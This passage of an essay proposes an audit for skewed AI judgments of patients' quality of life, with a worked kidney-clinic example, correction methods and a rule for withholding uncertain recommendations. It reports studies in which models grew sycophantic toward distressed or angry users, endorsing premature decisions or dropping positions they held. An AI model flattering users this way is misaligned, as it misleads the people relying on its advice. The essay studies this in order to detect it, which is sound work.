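4. So a utilitarian would accept human extinction, or a serious risk of it, to bring this about.

The essay cites Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one researcher's guess, and the essay concedes that the influential utilitarians it has in mind may not endorse extinction. It also notes that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of resources, but argues that this still shows whom utilitarians would favour if they had to choose.

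A utilitarian who wants to maximise expected welfare has a strong reason to keep humans alive and learn more before replacing them with AI systems, because extinction is permanent. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and the Center for AI Safety's method for finding a zero point for models could be slightly off, which would change which of their experiences count as good. Replacing humans now could therefore exchange billions of lives that contain real happiness for a universe with no feelings, or one with vast suffering. The philosopher R. M. Hare also argued, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), that utilitarians should usually follow ordinary moral rules, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes and favour themselves.

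This reply depends on uncertainty. If it became clear that AI lives were far better than human ones, and that the two couldn't coexist, the total view would favour the AI systems, and a utilitarian would have to accept that or give up the total view. The essay treats this as reason enough to reject the total view. It favours Eigenism, which weights each being's welfare by how closely connected that being is to the person deciding, so a parent may care more about their own child than a distant stranger or an AI system.

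Eigenism would greatly reduce the influence of a trillion distant lives, but it doesn't remove the need to judge lives correctly. A positive weight changes how much a life counts, not whether it is good or bad. If a model rates a woman's life at −1 when it is really +1, her son, who gives her welfare a hundred times the weight of a stranger's, will make the same mistake as a utilitarian and count it a hundred times as heavily.

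## How to find a skew before it affects a recommendation

Researchers have already tried most of the tests a developer would need to find a skew before anyone acts on a model's judgments, but nobody seems to have combined them into an audit of how a model judges people's lives. Developers' reports on new models don't include such an audit either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers political bias, social stereotypes and conversations about suicide. It also has a long chapter on the model's own welfare, but it lists no test that compares the model's ratings of people's lives with what those people report.

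Such an audit could have seven tests. In each, the tester should ask the model to rate the life and to give the rating at which it would call a life neutral. Without both ratings, the tester could mistake a gloomy rating for a demanding standard.

### Comparing ratings with people's own reports

The most informative test uses people who can rate their own lives. The tester collects notes or survey profiles for a few hundred people, along with each person's rating of their own life. The tester then gives the model everything except that rating, and the model rates each life on the same scale.

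The profiles must not reveal the answer. Powdthavee removed people's answers about happiness and life satisfaction from every profile, then ran a program to check that no trace of them remained. This is harder with hospital notes, because a nurse may have written "says she's happy with how things are" on any page.

The wording of the question also affects what is being tested. Powdthavee asked models to answer as the person would, which tests prediction. A model could correctly predict that a woman will rate her life 7 and still judge it to be a 4. If a hospital will rely on the model's judgment, the tester has to ask for that as well. The gap between the two answers shows how far the model's judgments differ from people's ratings of their own lives.

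The average offset is the mean of the model's rating minus the person's own. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 400 lives the standard error is

2 / √400 = 0.1

and the tester knows the average offset to within about 0.2 points either way. Smaller groups give much less precision. With 40 patients, the margin is about 0.6. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an offset of half a point in one group, the tester needs about 125 people in that group. The size of the whole audit therefore depends on the smallest group that the hospital wants to judge fairly.

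To check for compression, the tester fits a line:

own rating = c + d × model's rating

For a calibrated model, *c* is 0 and *d* is 1. If *d* is above 1, the model's ratings are closer together than its information justifies, and if *d* is below 1, they are too far apart. The line has to predict the person's rating from the model's, because even a calibrated model's ratings seem too close together when the tester groups people by their own answers.

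This comparison can't show whether people rate their own lives correctly or where a life becomes neutral. It can also miss errors that cancel out when different groups are analyzed together.

### Changing only what surrounds the life

Some errors show up without any self-reports, because the model gives different answers when nothing relevant has changed.

To test for mood-congruent bias, the tester uses the wedding, funeral and neutral remarks described earlier, each in a new conversation, and measures the average change in rating. This test needs fewer lives because each life is compared with itself. If the change varies between lives with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 lives are enough to measure the average to within about 0.2 points.

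*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found a large effect in a similar test of advice. It compared how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions when the user was distressed and when the user's tone was neutral. The researchers checked that the facts were the same in both versions. Distress raised the average endorsement score from 27.9 to 41.8. Gemini Pro's score rose by 25 points, while Claude Opus showed no significant change. These scores came from a second AI judge, which the researchers added because the first was one of the models under test. A test that asks the model for a number directly doesn't need a judge.

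A model's rating can stay the same while its advice changes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent assessments of an opinion with their replies to a user who held it. When the user was angry or distressed, several models were more likely to reply without taking a position on an opinion they had disagreed with in their own assessment. In one case, distress made this shift 57.9 percentage points more common. Claude changed little. A tester should therefore record both the rating and what the model tells the user.

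A model that doesn't react to the funeral may be insensitive to everything, so the tester also needs a sentence that ought to matter. When Cho and Koshiyama added one relevant sentence to a scenario, such as one saying a founder had ten years of experience or none, the difference between the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. In an audit of lives, the equivalent might be a sentence about untreated pain. The mood test can't detect a skew present in every context, because the same error appears in all the ratings and cancels when the tester compares them.

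Another test asks in separate conversations for the chance that the good in a life outweighs the bad and the chance that it doesn't. As with OptimismBench, the sum shows only whether the answers are coherent, because optimism cancels out of it. If a model answers 55 per cent and 65 per cent, the sum is 20 points too high. Averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second gives

(55 + 35) / 2 = 45 per cent

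which removes the tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. The 45 could still be far too high or too low.

The tester should also have the model rate lives one at a time and then in lists of about ten, in several different orders. The tester then calculates how much each rating and the overall spread change, and counts the lives that cross the model's own neutral point. Marks and Vollberg found that ratings of money became much more proportional in lists. This test can show that the format matters, but the tester needs self-reports to learn which format is more accurate.

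Marks and Vollberg also tried to explain models' choices between gambles using the models' own ratings of how the outcomes would feel. The ratings generally explained the choices no better than the amounts of money did. A model that rates lives accurately therefore may not base its recommendations on those ratings, so an audit has to test some recommendations as well.

### Tracing the error to its source

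If the comparison with self-reports reveals an offset, the tester can try to find out which facts produce it. For example, the tester can change a single fact in a description, such as whether the person is on dialysis, and compare the change in the model's rating with the difference in self-ratings between people who differ in that fact but are otherwise similar. Powdthavee varied income in a similar way, giving each of 2,000 survey profiles all ten income levels in turn.

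The survey figure has to measure the same thing as the test. Dialysis patients may also be older and poorer than other people, so the raw difference between the two groups' ratings would overstate the effect of dialysis itself. The descriptions also have to be believable. If one describes a man on dialysis who runs marathons, the model may give an odd rating because the combination is unusual.

Testing one disability doesn't show how a model treats others. Panda and colleagues found that the drop in tone was largest for hearing impairments, and that the quality of the answers also fell sharply for mobility impairments. Comparing two descriptions that differ in only one fact also can't reveal an error that affects both equally.

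Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it shows whether post-training introduced the error. Base models often give unusable answers to direct questions, so the tester can end a description of someone's life with "From 0 to 10, she rates her own life" and read off the probability the model assigns to each number. The model's rating is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The tester should use the same method for the assistant, so that any difference comes from the training and not the question. The comparison can't detect an error that both versions share.

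The last test measures the model's internal activity. Berg and Kaiser added a valence pattern to models, but a developer can also measure how strongly the pattern is present when a model reads a description. The developer takes descriptions of people who gave their own lives the same rating and checks whether the model rates those lives lower when the pattern is more negative. If it does, the model may be reacting to gloomy wording that has little to do with how the person feels.

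Emotion probes, which measure the activity of emotion vectors inside a model, could run while the model reads about a patient. There is some reason to expect their readings to be informative. Anthropic reports that the activity of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred. It has also used emotion probes while interviewing Mythos 5 about its circumstances. In Anthropic's welfare tests, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

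These readings need careful interpretation. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped how several models represent emotions internally and compared the maps with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotion words are. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, but in only 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. The maps were also slightly curved, so the midpoint of a straight line from negative to positive may not represent a feeling halfway between them. Choi and Weber built the maps only from texts whose emotion the model had classified correctly, about a fifth of the total for Gemma, so the pattern may be less reliable for notes that a model misclassifies.

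A model's internal signals can also differ from its words. *Section 5*, an outside summary of Anthropic's welfare tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 between probe readings and the emotion another model identified in Mythos Preview's replies. The readings therefore accounted for 3 to 21 per cent of the variation in expressed emotion. A probe also has no natural zero point separating good lives from bad ones, and it may pick up a relative's sadness instead of the patient's.

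### A worked audit

Suppose a kidney clinic wants a model to help plan patients' care. The clinic recruits 400 patients, 100 of them on dialysis, who each rate their own life from 0 to 10. The model rates the same lives from the patients' notes.

| Model's rating | Patients | Average self-rating | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 160 | 5.9 | −0.9 |
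| 6 | 80 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 40 | 7.0 | 0 |

The model's ratings average 5.0 and the patients' average 5.84, so the average offset is −0.84. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 0.2, and chance can't plausibly explain the offset. The best-fitting line is

own rating = 2.5 + 0.67 × model's rating

The slope has a margin of about 0.18, so it is clearly below 1. The model exaggerates the differences between patients and makes its largest errors about those it rates lowest, whose treatment is most likely to depend on the rating.

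The clinic then checks the dialysis patients separately. The model rates them 4.4 on average, but they rate themselves 5.9, an error of 1.5 points. For the other patients, the error is only 0.6. The remaining tests help explain the difference.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A funeral mentioned before the notes, instead of a neutral remark | Ratings fall by 0.3 |
| The chances that a life is good and that it isn't, added together | 104 per cent on average |
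| Lives rated in lists instead of singly | The spread of ratings grows by a fifth |
| "On dialysis" added to a description | The model's rating falls by 1.4; similar patients' self-ratings differ by 0.5 |
| The same addition, rated by the base model | The rating falls by 1.3 |
| Internal valence signal, among patients with equal self-ratings | No clear relation to the model's rating |

Dialysis lowers the model's ratings by 0.9 points more than the patients' own reports justify. That accounts for the gap between its errors for dialysis patients and for everyone else. The base model lowers its ratings almost as much, so pretraining is the more likely source, and changing how raters compare answers might not help much. The developer could try training on more accounts written by dialysis patients.

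The clinic concludes that it should not use the raw ratings for any of these patients, least of all those on dialysis. It should have the model rate one life at a time, because rating them in a list would exaggerate the differences even more. It should also send the notes in a new conversation, without the family's messages, because unrelated bad news lowers the ratings.

If the audit had found no skew, the clinic would have needed to check that the audit could detect one. It could have instructed a copy of the model to rate lives like a pessimist and run the whole audit on that copy. If the copy had also passed, the tests would have been too weak.

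### Correcting the ratings

The clinic can use the fitted line to correct the model's ratings. A rating of 3 becomes 4.5, and a rating of 7 becomes 7.2. Adding 0.84 to every rating would be worse, because it would leave the lowest ratings too low and make the highest ones too high.

A single line would give dialysis patients an average of 5.4, still half a point below their own ratings, so they need a separate line. The clinic should fit the lines on some patients and check them on others, because a line usually fits the data it came from better than new data. To do this well, it would need to recruit more dialysis patients. The correction applies only to this version of the model and this way of asking, so the clinic should repeat the audit when either changes.

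Recalibration adds no information about individuals, so two patients on the same ward whom the model rates 4 get the same corrected rating even if one of them is much happier.

A modest amount of human data can greatly reduce a model's error. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) used models to estimate the effects of experiments on people. Correcting the estimates with real answers from a quarter of the participants halved the typical error, from 0.224 to 0.112. But the people who answer have to resemble the people who don't. The researchers also drew 120,000 deliberately unrepresentative samples of participants and adjusted the results using the model's predictions, which reduced the error in only 40.7 per cent of the samples. If only the clinic's healthier patients complete the questionnaire, the model's predictions can't be relied on to make up for the missing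 answers.

Adding a warning to the prompt takes less work than collecting data, but it only indicates which way the model should adjust its ratings, not by how much. Suppose the clinic tells the model that it underrates patients, and every rating rises by one point. The ratings that were 4 are now right, those that were 3 are still 0.6 points too low, and those that were 7, which had been right, are a point too high. GPT-5.4 lowered its estimates when Cho and Koshiyama warned it about optimism, but nobody could tell whether the new estimates were more accurate.

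Prompts can still be useful as a temporary measure. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its app, and said it was working on a training fix for future models. A hospital that builds its own software on a model writes its own system prompt, so it might not benefit from the change to the app.

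### When several models agree

A hospital without patient self-reports might ask several models and trust the answer they agree on. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake they share. For example, if nine models each rate dialysis patients' lives a point too low, their average is also a point too low.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For *k* models with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

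k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models of the same kind would never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

Models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong.

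Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

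Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of the claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, but reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent instead lowers it to 6.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method, and rose slightly with another.

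They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, both are wrong about the second claim. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the models' shared errors. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

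A hospital could test models with pairs of opposing statements, such as "The good in her life outweighs the bad" and "The bad in her life outweighs the good". If two models each accept both statements, the hospital should distrust both models. If they consistently choose the second statement, they may be right, or they may have learned the same fear of disability from the same kinds of text. Nobody has measured how strongly models' errors about lives are correlated. Until someone does, agreement among models is weak evidence and should not count as a second opinion.

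### A rule for releasing a recommendation

Even a corrected rating leaves some doubt, and the zero point is disputed. A hospital can allow for both by releasing a recommendation only if it survives every plausible combination of the two. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before looking at the case, set a plausible range for the corrected rating and another for the zero point.
2. Calculate the benefit of the treatment with the lowest rating and the highest zero point, and again with the highest rating and the lowest zero point.
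3. If the same action is better both times, release the recommendation. If not, withhold it and tell the doctor which assumption it depends on.

Two calculations are enough if the benefit of extending a life always rises with the rating and falls with the zero point. Setting the ranges in advance stops anyone from adjusting them to get the answer they want.

Suppose a patient at the clinic has a corrected rating of 5.9, with half a point of doubt either way, and the plausible zero points run from 2 to 5. As in the earlier example, a treatment has a 50 per cent chance of giving her 24 more months. If *w* is her rating and *z* is the zero point, then

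expected benefit = 12 × (w − z) − cost

| Treatment | Benefit if w = 5.4 and z = 5 | Benefit if w = 6.4 and z = 2 | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, costing her 12 point-months | −7.2 | +40.8 | No |
| Mild, costing her 2 point-months | +2.8 | +50.8 | Yes, recommend treatment |

The model can recommend the mild treatment regardless of where the zero point is. For the unpleasant one, it should tell the doctor that the answer depends on how good a life has to be before more of it is worth having. If the patient can speak, the doctor should ask her.

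The half point of doubt applies to the average for patients with her rating. Individual patients vary more than that, and her own life could easily be 2 points better or worse than the average. The average is still the right figure for calculating an expected benefit, and a range wide enough to cover every patient would rule out almost every recommendation. But because patients vary so much, asking her would usually help more than improving the audit.

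The stricter rule leaves the decision to the patient or her doctors. Someone might object that this is too cautious, because if zero points of 2 and 5 are equally likely, the expected benefit of the unpleasant treatment is 12 × (5.9 − 3.5) − 12 = +16.8, which is a good reason to go ahead. But the equal odds are a guess about a disputed question in ethics, and a hospital that built the guess into its software would apply it to everyone without telling them.

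Withholding a recommendation also affects what happens to the patient. In the case of M, refusing to weigh her life at all would have meant continued feeding. So the hospital needs to choose in advance what happens when the rule blocks a recommendation. A short trial of treatment is often a reasonable default, as in the earlier example of continued feeding.

### If people's reports are wrong

Calibrating a model to self-reports assumes that people rate their own lives correctly. If Benatar is right that people rate their lives much too highly, the clinic's correction would have made the model worse.

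This objection applies only to the parts of the audit that depend on self-reports: the offset, the slope, the comparison with survey data and the test of internal signals. Other errors can be identified whether or not self-reports are accurate, such as when a model rates a life lower after reading about an unrelated funeral or gives inconsistent answers to opposite questions.

The clinic can also widen the range in the release rule to account for its doubts about self-reports. If patients may overrate their lives by as much as one point, the lowest plausible rating for the patient above falls from 5.4 to 4.4. With a zero point of 5, the benefit of the mild treatment is then 12 × (−0.6) − 2 = −9.2, so the recommendation no longer holds.

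That may be too pessimistic, because the benefit depends only on the difference between *w* and *z*. Someone who uses high numbers for everything will rate both her own life and the neutral point too high, so the two errors cancel. The clinic can therefore ask each patient to rate both her own life and a life that is neither good nor bad. The difference between the two ratings is more trustworthy than either rating alone.

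This wouldn't help with a patient who sincerely but wrongly remembers most of her days as pleasant. To check for such errors, the clinic could ask a smaller group of patients to record their moods at random moments for a week, as Riis's dialysis patients did. The clinic should widen the range downwards if the recorded moods are worse than the patients' summaries suggest, but has less reason to if the two match, as they did in that study.

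### If there are no reports

Some patients can't report on their lives, but the clinic can still measure how much a model's errors grow when it has less information. It takes patients who can speak, removes everything they said from their notes, and has the model rate their lives from what remains. If the average offset grows from −0.8 to −1.4, the model rates these patients 0.6 points lower when their own statements are missing, and it may well do the same to patients whose condition prevents them from speaking.

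The clinic can repeat this with people whose conditions are progressively closer to the patient's, such as people who can answer only yes or no, and people who have recovered enough to describe a period of severe impairment. If the offset stays about the same across these groups, the clinic has more reason to assume that it also applies to someone who can't answer at all. If it changes from group to group, the plausible range for the patient should be much wider. People who recovered may also have felt better or worse while impaired than people who never recover.

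Researchers can check some parts of the judgment directly. A model could predict which activities will calm the woman with severe brain damage and which procedures will distress her, and nurses who haven't seen the predictions could record her reactions. For frogs or farm animals, it could predict which places they will return to and which they will avoid. A model that gets these predictions wrong is a poor guide to how good the life is, but even a model with accurate predictions might misjudge how much each experience matters or how the good and the bad add up.

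The plausible range for the woman in the opening case would probably include both good and bad lives. The rule would then prevent the model from recommending an end to feeding on the grounds that her life is bad, or years more of it on the grounds that her life is good. The model could still recommend treating any pain and observing her closely for a month, unless there was evidence in the notes that the month would be agony.
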